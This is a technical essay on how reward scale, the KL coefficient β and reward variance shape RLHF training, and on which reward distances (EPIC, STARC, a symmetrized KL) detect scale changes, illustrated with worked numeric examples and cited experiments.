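Developers can also change reward scale while trying to fix something else. For example, reward models often favour long answers, and a common remedy is to estimate how much weight the reward puts on length and subtract that part. Lamparth and colleagues work out how this affects the reward's overall size, measured as its root mean square over a chosen set of responses.

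Suppose a reward is the sum of a quality score and a length score, which are uncorrelated and each have mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the length score reduces the reward's size from √2, about 1.41, to 1. Training on the corrected reward with KL coefficient β has the same target as rescaling that reward to the original size and training with 1.41β. In general, if α is the old size divided by the new one, the effective coefficient shifts from β to αβ.

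Removing length can also make the reward larger. If the quality score has weight 1, the length score has weight 0.5 and their correlation is −0.8, the two partly cancel. Removing length then raises the reward's size from 0.67 to 1, and α is 0.67.

Suppose a developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, with the same β, and finds that the second policy is more flattering. The correction may have redirected training towards flattery, or it may have changed how far the policy moves overall. Lamparth and colleagues suggest separating these effects by restoring the reward to its original scale, repeating the comparison at several values of β, or reporting the reward's scale before and after the correction.

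In the first example, restoring the corrected reward to its old size multiplies the weight on quality by 1.41, although the correction was meant to affect only length. Without rescaling, the weight on quality stays the same and the reward's total influence on the policy falls. A developer has to decide which of these to hold constant, and a scale-invariant distance can't inform that decision because it is zero between the two corrected rewards.

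Their own main experiment kept β fixed at 0.02 for every penalty strength. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a Skywork reward model's scores minus a length penalty. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty clearly caused the change. But a comparison at one β does not show how much of the change came from the reward's new direction and how much from its new size. GRPO often rescales rewards itself, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

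### Retuning β

The main reply to this argument is that scale and β are interchangeable, so scale is a setting and not a property of the reward model. Trying a suitable range of β values for each reward model will produce the same policies for a reward and for ten times that reward. Researchers do adjust β in this way. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), which trains language models to predict human reading times, used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative mean squared error, was so large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers also often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target value. A reward and its positive multiples then have the same optimal policy, whatever the starting β.

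The reply is correct when one reward is a multiple of the other, but two different reward models almost never are, and β is only one number. Suppose one model has a typical gap of 1 on both coding and health questions, and another has a gap of 0.2 on coding and 5 on health. To match the first model's policy, we would have to divide the second model's β by 5 for coding but multiply it by 5 for health, and no single value does both. Even without such a pattern, a developer could retune β to equalize the rewards' standard deviations, the trained policies' KL divergences or their final quality, and these will usually lead to different values.

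Retuning also means that testing ten reward models at five values of β takes fifty training runs, when reward distances were meant to avoid training policies at all. Researchers often hold β fixed instead, as Lamparth and colleagues did, but then they are also testing each reward model's scale. A reward model can score best in such a comparison because its scale happens to suit the chosen β.

Finally, training methods with the same optimum can give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers training in k rounds, each using the previous round's policy as its reference. If every round reaches its optimum, the final policy is the same as from one round at β/k. In the experiments, the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but the repeated rounds gave a significantly higher true reward. Multiplying the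 rewards by k is a closer match to dividing β by k, because the two objectives differ only by a constant factor. That factor still multiplies the gradient, so it can change the speed of training.

### A distance that keeps scale

If β is fixed, a natural way to compare two reward functions is to compare their optimal policies. Call the rewards r₁ and r₂ and the optimal policies π₁ and π₂. For any response,

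log(π₁/π₂) = (r₁ − r₂)/β − log Z₁ + log Z₂.

The average of this under π₁ is KL(π₁, π₂), and minus its average under π₂ is KL(π₂, π₁). When we add the two divergences, the Z terms cancel, and the symmetrized KL is

D(r₁, r₂) = (1/β) × (E₁[r₁ − r₂] − E₂[r₁ − r₂]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over responses from π₁ and π₂. With many prompts, we average D over them. It is zero exactly when the rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. Multiplied by β, it equals the regret under r₁ of training on r₂ plus the regret under r₂ of training on r₁. EPIC and STARC only bound a regret that ignores the penalty, whereas here the relation is exact.

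For the two-response example at β = 1, the results are as follows.

| Rewards compared with 1 and 0 | EPIC distance | Symmetrized KL |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 2.42 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The last two rows show a drawback of keeping scale. Under the symmetrized KL, a reward is further from ten times itself than from its own reversal. Rewards of 0.1 and 0 are also only 0.01 from their reversal, which resembles the complaint that Skalse and colleagues made about L2 distance. This small distance accurately describes the optimal policies, because two weak rewards with opposite rankings both leave the policy near the reference, but it is misleading about which responses score higher. EPIC is the right distance for checking whether two reward models encode the same goal, while predicting whether they will produce the same policy at a given β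 requires something like D.

No published reward distance appears to take this form. The survey by Yu and colleagues covers EPIC, DARD and STARC, which all remove scale. The symmetrized KL is familiar in statistics, however, as the Jeffreys divergence. *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities between densities* (2020) shows that the normalizing constant drops out of it for exponential families, which include these optimal policies. *Fast approximations of the Jeffreys divergence between univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2021) gives an equivalent formula.

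The closest counterpart for rewards is in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), which studies what happens when an approximate reward replaces the intended one. It expresses the KL divergence in each direction as a weighted average of the variance of r₁ − r₂, taken under the optimal policies for every blend of the two rewards. Adding the two directions, and writing β explicitly, gives

D(r₁, r₂) = (1/β²) × average over blends of Var(r₁ − r₂).

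If both rewards follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, the variance is the same for every blend. Training on the approximate reward r₂ then leaves a fraction Var(r₁ − r₂)/Var(r₁) of the divergence that existed before training. If r₂ = 0.1 × r₁, that fraction is 0.81, even though the two rewards are perfectly correlated. The fraction is almost the same, 0.80, in the two-response example, which is far from normal.

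*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) already evaluates image and language generation using the exact KL between two such policies, which it estimates from a common pool of samples. But it standardizes the rewards first, so its measure ignores scale too.

Using D on real reward models would raise two problems. First, it does not obey the triangle inequality, because when rewards are small, doubling the difference between them roughly quadruples D. It therefore lacks the guarantee that EPIC gives when reward models are compared with a stand-in for the ground truth. Second, D is hard to estimate without training the policies. One can sample responses from the reference policy and weight each by exp(r/β), but at a β as small as 0.05 a single high-reward sample can outweigh all the others.

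## The case for measuring reward variance under the policy being trained

The optimal policy is where training would end if it ran long enough, but most RLHF runs stop much earlier. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually train for only a few passes over the prompts, because the ground-truth reward can start to fall if training goes on too long. In a short run it matters how quickly the policy improves, and Razin and colleagues argue that this depends on reward variance.

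Like EPIC and STARC, this approach avoids crediting a reward model merely for producing big numbers. It first puts all reward models on a common overall scale, then measures how much each model's rewards vary across the responses that this particular policy is likely to give. The scale must come from something other than the spread of rewards under the policy itself, such as a fixed benchmark of responses, because dividing by that spread would give every model the same variance.

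For example, suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of responses A, B and C, and the policy produces A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Reward model P gives the three responses 0, 1 and 2, as before. A new reward model, M, gives them 0, 0.1 and 1.78.

| Reward model | Rewards of A, B, C | Variance on the benchmark | Variance under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| M | 0, 0.1, 1.78 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

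The two models rank the responses identically and have the same overall scale. But nearly all the difference in M's rewards is between C and the other responses. This policy rarely produces C, so the responses it usually produces get nearly the same reward from M.

### Why low variance makes the gradient small

The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every response to every prompt. If we raise the logit of response y slightly, its probability π(y) grows at the rate π(y) × (1 − π(y)), and the probability of any other response z shrinks at the rate π(y) × π(z). Multiplying each change by the corresponding reward and adding them up gives the effect on expected reward:

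gradient for y = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The absolute values of these gradients add up to the average distance between a response's reward and the mean. That average is never more than the reward's standard deviation, so the size of the whole gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance.

With the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the gradients under reward model P are −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. Their absolute values add up to 0.70, just below the reward's standard deviation of 0.78. Reward model Q gives a tenth of P's rewards, so the sum and the standard deviation are also a tenth as large. A KL penalty doesn't change these gradients at the start of training.

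Real language models build responses token by token, and all responses share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for this case. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for each prompt

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × (standard deviation)^(2/3),

where L is the response length in tokens and J measures how strongly the parameters can affect the next-token logits. The exponent makes this bound weaker than the tabular one. A standard deviation of 0.01 contributes a factor of 0.046 instead of 0.01, but the gradient still vanishes as the standard deviation goes to zero.

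Razin and colleagues later extended the bound to training with a KL penalty, and their proof shows where the exponent comes from. It splits responses by whether their rewards are within a cutoff c of the average. Those within c contribute at most 2LJ × c to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have a total probability of at most variance/c², so they contribute at most 4LJ × variance/c². Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes the total bound 6LJ × variance^(1/3), which matches the formula above.

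If a policy's answers to a prompt all get about the same reward, the gradient vanishes and gives the policy no direction to improve, even if every answer is terrible. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing the model a good answer. PPO still has the problem because, as the 2023 paper proves, its gradient differs from the ordinary policy gradient by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved since the current PPO iteration began. That distance is zero at the start of each iteration.

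Razin and colleagues also looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had a substantial number of prompts where the rewards barely varied and the average reward was well below the best possible. Reinforcement learning raised the reward only slightly on these prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for randomness was not enough to fix this.

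A short round of supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. Fine-tuning changes the policy but not the reward function, which makes sense as a remedy if low variance depends on both.

### How long training takes

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. The main technical step in the 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues rules this out by showing that when the variance is low, it can only grow slowly, and the gradient also stays small.

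For a tabular policy and a single training prompt, the time needed to raise the expected reward by g is at least

2 × (1 − e^(−g/2)) / standard deviation,

where time means the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. To gain 0.5, the policy needs at least 4.4 units of time if the standard deviation is 0.1, and at least 44 if it is 0.01.

For a general language model, the time needed to achieve a given reward gain is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the average reward variance across the training prompts. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to gains in any reward, including the ground-truth reward, and on any prompt.

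The general bound is too loose to predict how long a real run will take. Its constant contains a factor of 1/(8L²), which is 1 in 8 million for responses of 1,000 tokens. The constant also depends on J, which could in theory grow during training and offset the low variance, although Razin and colleagues found that variance still tracked training speed in their experiments. Low variance guarantees slow progress, but high variance isn't enough for fast progress, because an inaccurate reward model with high variance can move the policy quickly towards bad answers.

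The paper then proves that **a more accurate reward model can increase the ground-truth reward more slowly**. For any tabular starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the ground-truth reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost entirely inaccurate model makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model ranks one good response highest and orders all other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but the policy still moves directly toward the good response. If the KL coefficient is small enough, the time this takes is at most proportional to one over the response's initial probability, so "quickly" assumes that the starting policy already gives the response fairly often.

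A small reward scale is enough to prove the slow half of this result. For any T, the theorem gives a minimum time of 2 × (1 − e^(−g/2)) × T, which is the tabular bound with a standard deviation of 1/T. Dividing the ground-truth reward by T produces such a reward model. This division puts all the rewards in a narrow interval around zero, and putting reward models on a common scale would undo it.

But Razin and colleagues' proof sketch gives another way to build an accurate reward model that makes training slow. The model gives roughly the same reward to all the responses the policy is at all likely to produce, and still ranks them correctly. If it gives some rare responses widely different rewards, as M does, its variance under the policy stays low after normalization.

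The last theorem shows that **different starting policies need different reward models**. Suppose D and E are both good responses. One reward model gives 1 to D and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for E. If the policy produces D 10% of the time and E one time in a million, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.3 under the first model and 0.001 under the second. The second model is better for training a policy with these probabilities reversed. The theorem compares policies that start with the same expected ground-truth reward.

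This is the clearest argument for measuring variance under the policy, because the two reward models have the same scale. It also means that a leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score cannot rank them correctly for every language model.

These results depend on using policy gradients. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the reward model's ranking of the answers affects which one is kept, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting.

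### Speed and target

Multiplying every reward by c while leaving β alone changes both the policy's target and how fast the policy moves towards it, two effects that are easy to confuse. The new objective is c times the objective with the original rewards and a KL coefficient of β/c. With plain gradient ascent, the run is therefore identical to one with the original rewards, a KL coefficient of β/c and a learning rate c times as high.

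We can separate the two effects by changing β as well. In the table below, a prompt has two responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The initial speed is how fast the gap between their logits grows at the start of training.

| Rewards | β | Initial speed | Target probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 5 | 99.995% |
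| 10 and 0 | 10 | 5 | 73.1% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 99.995% |

Developers normally use the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size, so a constant factor in the gradient almost cancels out. With Adam, all four runs would start at about the same speed, but their targets would still differ.

Razin and colleagues assume plain gradient ascent with very small steps, so their prediction that uniformly smaller rewards slow training may not hold with Adam. At a fixed β, smaller rewards would still limit how far the policy moves, but by moving the target closer to the reference policy.

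Adam doesn't correct an imbalance between prompts. If the reward gaps are about 1 on coding prompts and 0.01 on health prompts, the coding prompts supply roughly 100 times as much of the gradient. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, which leaves that ratio unchanged. Razin and colleagues make this point in the 2023 paper, and the problem persisted in their GRUE experiments, which used Adam. Multiplying all rewards by 100 wouldn't change the ratio either.

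When rewards are small compared with β, lower reward variance on a prompt also puts the optimal policy closer to the reference policy, so a low-variance prompt has both a weak gradient and a nearby target. At a smaller β, the gradient can be weak even when the target isn't nearby. At β = 0.1, for example, the optimal policies for P and M both give C more than 99% of the time. But if P is the ground truth, the expected ground-truth reward initially rises about ten times as fast when we train on P as when we train on M.

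### Why larger rewards are not a cure

Razin and colleagues advise against trying to fix low reward variance by multiplying all the rewards by a large number. Developers estimate the gradient from a limited sample of responses, and when the true gradient is tiny, these estimates may be mostly noise. Scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise along with the signal. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments, it did not change the trends they had observed.

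This explanation fits M better than Q. Q's rewards are a tenth of P's, so the sampling noise they produce is also a tenth as large, and Q is no noisier than P relative to its signal. Under M, most of the useful information comes from C, which the policy gives 1% of the time. A batch of 16 responses will contain no C about 85% of the time, and multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't make C appear. In both cases, larger rewards at a fixed β also weaken the KL penalty.

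Razin and colleagues leave open how best to raise the variance. They suggest sampling more responses for each prompt, or training the reward model to leave a wider margin between good and bad answers. In theory, natural policy gradient, a different optimization method, would also solve the problem. But it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for models with billions of parameters.

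### Same target, different results

Even two runs with the same reward model, starting policy and target can end differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides an example in its experiments with repeated rounds of training. Between rounds, a reference reset makes the current policy the new reference policy. In theory, k rounds have the same target as one round at β/k, because each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization.

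The researchers trained four models to summarize Reddit posts. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training comparisons and measured how often each trained model's summary beat a reference summary.

| Model | Win rate with a fixed reference | Win rate with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
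| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably. For Pythia 1B, the researchers also tried lower values of β with a fixed reference, but none reached the gold score achieved with resets.

They think resets steer training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the reward. In their Pythia 1B run, the gradient jumped after each reset and then shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Their theoretical argument for this link assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so it doesn't strictly apply to text. Resets also take many more training steps, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from flatness.

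Whatever the explanation, one could not have predicted these results from the optimal policies alone, or from reward variance at the start of training, because that variance is the same with and without resets.

### Errors that help and errors that hurt

Shang and colleagues show that low reward variance, which has so far looked like a defect, sometimes accompanies faster learning. They study training on a single prompt, with exact gradients and no KL penalty, when the proxy reward differs from the ground-truth reward on some responses. They sort these errors by their effect on training.

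Some errors in the proxy reward are mostly harmless. If a response's proxy reward is below the policy's initial average, the response generally loses probability, and exactly how low the reward is usually doesn't matter. A wrong reward for a very improbable response also has almost no effect for a long time. This is true even with exact gradients, which include every response, because each response's influence is proportional to its probability.

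The familiar harmful error in a proxy reward is giving a bad response the highest reward, which leads the policy to learn to produce it. But giving a bad response a middling reward can also do harm. If that response is much more common than the best one, the policy can concentrate its probability on it for a long time.

Some reward errors help training. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre response that has the correct, middling reward, and giving that response a low reward instead can prevent this. Shang and colleagues prove that the extra time needed to train on the ground truth, compared with the erroneous reward, grows without limit as the best response becomes less likely under the initial policy.

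P and M illustrate the helpful case. Suppose P is the ground truth, so B is a mediocre response and C is the best one. M gives B a reward of only 0.1. Under the tabular equations, with the same starting probabilities and no KL penalty, training on P quickly raises the expected ground-truth reward to almost 1, because the policy switches from A to B. But the policy then produces C less than 1% of the time, and C doesn't become the most common response until about time 400. Training on M makes slower progress at first, but C becomes the most common response at about time 50.

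So M is a worse teacher than P for a very short run but a better one for a longer run. Initial variance, 0.03 for M and 0.27 for P, predicts the early result but not the later one. Under P, the variance falls below 0.01 once the policy settles on B, and training stalls. Shang and colleagues note the same pattern in their theorem, where the ground-truth reward starts with the higher variance but loses it during training. A single measurement before training would miss this drop.

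EPIC and STARC measure how far a reward function departs from the ground truth's ordering of policies. Dividing P by ten preserves that ordering but slows plain gradient ascent. M gets the policy to the best response sooner, even though it changes the ordering and its EPIC distance from P on the benchmark is 0.23. As Shang and colleagues point out, an error that preserves the ordering can therefore be harmful, and one that changes it can be harmless or even helpful.

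Shang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that training on one response has no direct effect on the logit of another. In a language model, similar responses share features, so making one more likely often makes the others more likely too. They find that if the mediocre response resembles the best one, the policy's attraction to it need not delay training. If the two are extremely similar, the policy may even need the mediocre response's reward to find the best response. If the two responses' features point in opposite directions, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best response.

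They also tested the idea on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the half-points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the model learned both instructions quickly from half-points but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. The model's initial probability of following each instruction matters, but a developer can't choose between the rewards from that alone.

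## Which differences in scale the distances miss and which they detect

One reward model can give larger rewards than another on every prompt, larger rewards on some prompts only, or wider gaps between some responses to the same prompt. EPIC and STARC ignore only the first of these differences, as four small examples show. The numbers are calculated from the definitions and don't come from published experiments.

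Each example keeps the ranking of responses to every prompt, so ranking accuracy never changes. Only the gaps between rewards change, and each measure depends on a different feature of those gaps:

- Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap.
- A correlation computed separately for each prompt depends on the ratios between gaps on that prompt.
- EPIC and STARC depend on the ratios between all gaps, including gaps on different prompts.
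- The optimal policy at a fixed β depends on the gaps themselves.

Unless stated otherwise, the coverage distribution gives every response equal weight. The distances are in EPIC's units. With the same weights, the L2 version of STARC gives exactly twice these values.

### One constant for all rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same constant c does not change their ratios, so the EPIC and STARC distances between the original and scaled rewards are 0. The reward variance still changes, and so does the optimal policy at a fixed β.

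In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues picture each reward function as an arrow. Every STARC metric is within constant factors of the angle between two arrows, which doesn't depend on their lengths.

The constant matters even without a KL penalty if developers add rewards together. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 3. The second response has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we replace the helpfulness model with one whose scores are ten times as large, the first response has the higher total, 20 to 3. The distance between the two helpfulness models is 0, but the distance between the two combined rewards is 1, the maximum. Developers who combine reward models therefore need to compare the combined rewards as well as the individual models.

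### A different constant for each prompt

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a reward model gives the two responses to each prompt rewards of 1 and −1. A second reward model gives the same rewards on the first prompt but 0.001 and −0.001 on the second. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues shrank the rewards on half their prompts in the same way.

The rewards for each prompt already average zero, so the pooled correlation is

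ρ = ½(1 + 0.001) / √(1 × ½(1 + 0.001²)) ≈ 0.708,

and the EPIC distance is √((1 − 0.708)/2), or about 0.38. In the geometric picture, the arrow has turned by about 45 degrees.

A correlation computed separately for each prompt is still 1. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) includes such a measure, row-wise Pearson correlation, among its tests of reward models. When a prompt has only two responses, this correlation can only be 1 or −1, so it adds no information beyond ranking accuracy.

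The best response to each prompt is the same under both reward models, but the ordering of policies is different. Consider two policies:

| | Better response to prompt 1 | Better response to prompt 2 | Expected reward, original | Expected reward, second prompt shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy S | 51% of the time | Never | −0.49 | 0.0095 |
| Policy T | 50% of the time | Always | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

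After the change, a gain of one percentage point on the first prompt is worth more than getting the second prompt completely right. STARC distances are zero only when two rewards order all policies identically, so the distance between the original and changed rewards must be positive.

Without a KL penalty, the two reward models have the same optimal policy, which answers both prompts perfectly and never has to make this trade. The regret that EPIC's bound limits is therefore zero. But Skalse and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on what policies reveal about rewards that practical algorithms may not find a globally optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. This applies to language models, which share parameters across prompts and whose training usually stops early.

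More generally, suppose the original rewards have the same variance on every prompt, and the new model multiplies the rewards for prompt x by c(x). The correlation is then

ρ = average of c(x) / √(average of c(x)²).

This equals 1 only if c(x) is the same for every prompt. The distances therefore detect per-prompt scale, but they poorly measure its effect on a KL-regularized policy. In the next table, the second prompt's rewards are shrunk by different amounts, and the reference policy is assumed to give both responses equal probability.

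| Second prompt's rewards multiplied by | EPIC distance | Optimal probability of its better response at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 60% |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 51% |

Most of the distance builds up while the optimal policy barely changes. Between factors of 0.1 and 0.001, the policy loses almost all its preference for the better response, but the distance rises by less than 0.05.

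The distances also don't distinguish between shrinking one prompt's rewards and growing the other's. Rewards of ±1 on one prompt and ±0.001 on a second are at distance 0 from rewards of ±1,000 and ±1 on the same prompts. At β = 1, the first pair leaves the policy's probability of choosing the higher-reward response to the second prompt almost at 50%, while the second pair raises it to 88%.

To detect the change, we have to check the reward variance on each prompt, because the average over prompts can hide it too. If the policy gives each response half the time, the variance on the second prompt falls by a factor of a million, but the average falls only from 1 to 0.5. Rescaling all the rewards to an overall standard deviation of 1 then brings the average back to 1.

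### Uneven changes within a prompt

Suppose the rewards of A, B and C change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.1 and 2. The order and the range stay the same, but B is now much closer to A than to C. The correlation between the old and new rewards is 0.89 and the EPIC distance is 0.24 when all three have equal weight. The distance is 0.26 when they are weighted by their original reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

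This also changes how policies rank, because always giving B used to be worth as much as an even mix of A and C but is now worth much less.

At β = 1, the optimal probability of B falls from 0.29 to 0.14, while C's rises from 0.53 to 0.64. Retuning β can't undo this, because at every β the factor by which C gains on A is the square of the factor by which B gains on A under the original rewards, but its twentieth power under the new ones. Reward variance barely reflects the change, rising only from 0.61 to 0.62 under the reference policy.

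With more responses, two reward models can rank every response in the same order and still give almost uncorrelated rewards. Suppose one model's rewards for 1,000 responses are evenly spaced, while nearly all of the range in the other's rewards is the gap between the best response and the second best. The correlation is about 0.05 and the distance is about 0.69, close to the 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

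Developers sometimes make such changes on purpose. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

log sigmoid(r − reference reward),

where the reference reward belongs to a response to the same prompt that is already good enough. Above that level, further gains in r soon count for little.

In their example, people prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and a second response to the reference 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw Bradley-Terry rewards multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With the transformed rewards, the factor is 1.01. The EPIC distance between the raw and transformed rewards is only 0.16 if we take the reference response and these two as the coverage.

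Wang and colleagues subtract the reference reward before applying the log-sigmoid because preference data don't fix a zero point for each prompt. Without this step, the log-sigmoid would turn a harmless shift into a difference in scale. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have the same gaps as rewards of 5, 6 and 7. After a log-sigmoid, the gaps are 0.38 and 0.19 in the first set and 0.004 and 0.002 in the second.

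### Spread on unlikely responses

The fourth change is also uneven within a prompt, but its effect depends on which responses the policy tends to give. Suppose the policy gives A and B 49.95% of the time each and C 0.1% of the time, and their rewards change from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 0.01 and 1.

With equal weights, the reward variance rises from 0.17 to 0.22. With the policy's probabilities as weights, it falls from 0.063 to 0.001, for the same reason that reward model M had a low variance. The EPIC distance is 0.25 with equal weights and 0.61 with the policy's probabilities.

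The wrong coverage distribution can hide such a difference almost entirely. If B's reward starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the distance is 0.04 with equal weights and 0.42 with the policy's weights. As long as every response has some weight, changing the coverage can't reduce a positive distance to zero. Gleave and colleagues note that a state outside the coverage has no effect on the distance.

Measuring the distance on the policy's own responses can hide a different kind of error. Suppose the original rewards are correct, and a faulty reward model gives C a reward of −1 instead of 1, which changes the ranking. The distance is 0.91 with equal weights but only 0.13 with the policy's, because the policy rarely gives C. At β = 0.05, however, the optimal policy gives C 98% of the time under the correct rewards and almost never under the faulty ones.

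The same weakness appeared with the misleading Mirage reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment. Its distance from the ground truth was 0.00005 when coverage came from an expert's behaviour. Coverage mattered much less for their learned rewards, whose distances varied by less than a factor of two across random, expert and mixed behaviour and whose ranking stayed the same.

For RLHF, this favours a mixture of responses from the reference policy and from policies trained on other reward models. The first group shows what the policy will produce early in training, and the second includes responses it may produce later. A fixed benchmark can add rare responses, but weighting every possible token string equally would mostly measure rewards for gibberish.

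These distances are also hard to estimate from samples. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that computing EPIC's canonical rewards exactly requires access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. With text, one has to estimate each prompt's average reward from a few responses. In the fourth example, ten samples from the policy will contain no C about 99% of the time. If only A and B appear, the estimated correlation for that prompt is 1 and the estimated distance is 0, although the true distance under the policy is 0.61.

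### What each measure detects

| Change | Ranking accuracy | Per-prompt correlation | EPIC distance (double for L2 STARC) | Reward variance | KL-regularized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards × c | Unchanged | 1 | 0 | × c² | Same as the original at β/c |
| Second prompt × 0.001 | Unchanged | 1 on both prompts | 0.38 | One millionth on the second prompt | Second prompt has an effective coefficient of 1,000β |
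| 0, 1, 2 becomes 0, 0.1, 2 | Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.61 to 0.62 under the reference policy | B falls from 0.29 to 0.14 at β = 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 becomes 0, 0.01, 1, with C rare | Unchanged | 0.87 with equal weights, 0.25 with the policy's | 0.25 with equal weights, 0.61 with the policy's | 0.063 to 0.001 under the policy | B falls from 0.62 to 0.50 at β = 1 |

EPIC and STARC ignore a change in scale only when it multiplies all rewards by the same constant. Ranking accuracy misses all four changes, including three that no single new value of β can undo. Per-prompt correlation detects uneven gaps within a prompt but misses differences in scale between prompts.

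A measure that ignores a lot can still predict well if training ignores the same things. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that accuracy predicted people's ratings of the trained language models better than row-wise correlation did. But those models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and doesn't use the size of the reward gap between them.

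Training with a KL penalty can also depend on rankings alone if developers transform the rewards first. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reward with the chance that the reward model scores the response above a fresh response from the reference policy, counting ties as half a win. With reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the transformed rewards of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90, whether the originals were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 0.1 and 2. The transformation removes all four changes in the table before training begins.

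This also discards any information in the size of the gaps. After the change in the fourth example, B's reward is 0.01 above A's and C's is 0.99 above B's. The transformation turns these gaps into about 0.50 and 0.25, so the smaller gap becomes the larger one.

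## Experiments that change reward sizes and keep rankings fixed

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that if a reward model ranks every response to a prompt correctly, its optimal policy has a higher expected ground-truth reward than the reference policy, whatever the sizes of the rewards. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that rises with its reward. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is. If the reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.001, and β = 0.05, the optimal policy chooses the better one only 50.5% of the time.

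The cleanest way to test how much reward sizes matter would be to train twice on the same reward function, changing only the sizes. The closest published test is part of a larger experiment by Razin and colleagues.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Human judgements are expensive, so Razin and colleagues treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They used it to relabel the response pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After filtering out long examples, 41,419 samples remained. They trained reward models on 80% of these and used the prompts from the other 8,284 for RLHF. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model first fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset, AlpacaFarm.

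The experiment compared six reward models. Five were trained in ways that differed only in their preference pairs. For the first, the policy itself wrote both responses in every pair. For the fifth, all the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the other three used mixtures of these two sources. The sixth model needed no training. It used ArmoRM's rewards but multiplied them by 0.001 on half the RLHF prompts. This leaves the ranking of responses to every prompt unchanged, so the model is perfectly accurate.

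To put the reward models on a common scale, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts. For each reward model, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 5,000 rewards, then subtracted that mean from each reward and divided by that standard deviation throughout training and evaluation. The reward variances below are on this scale.

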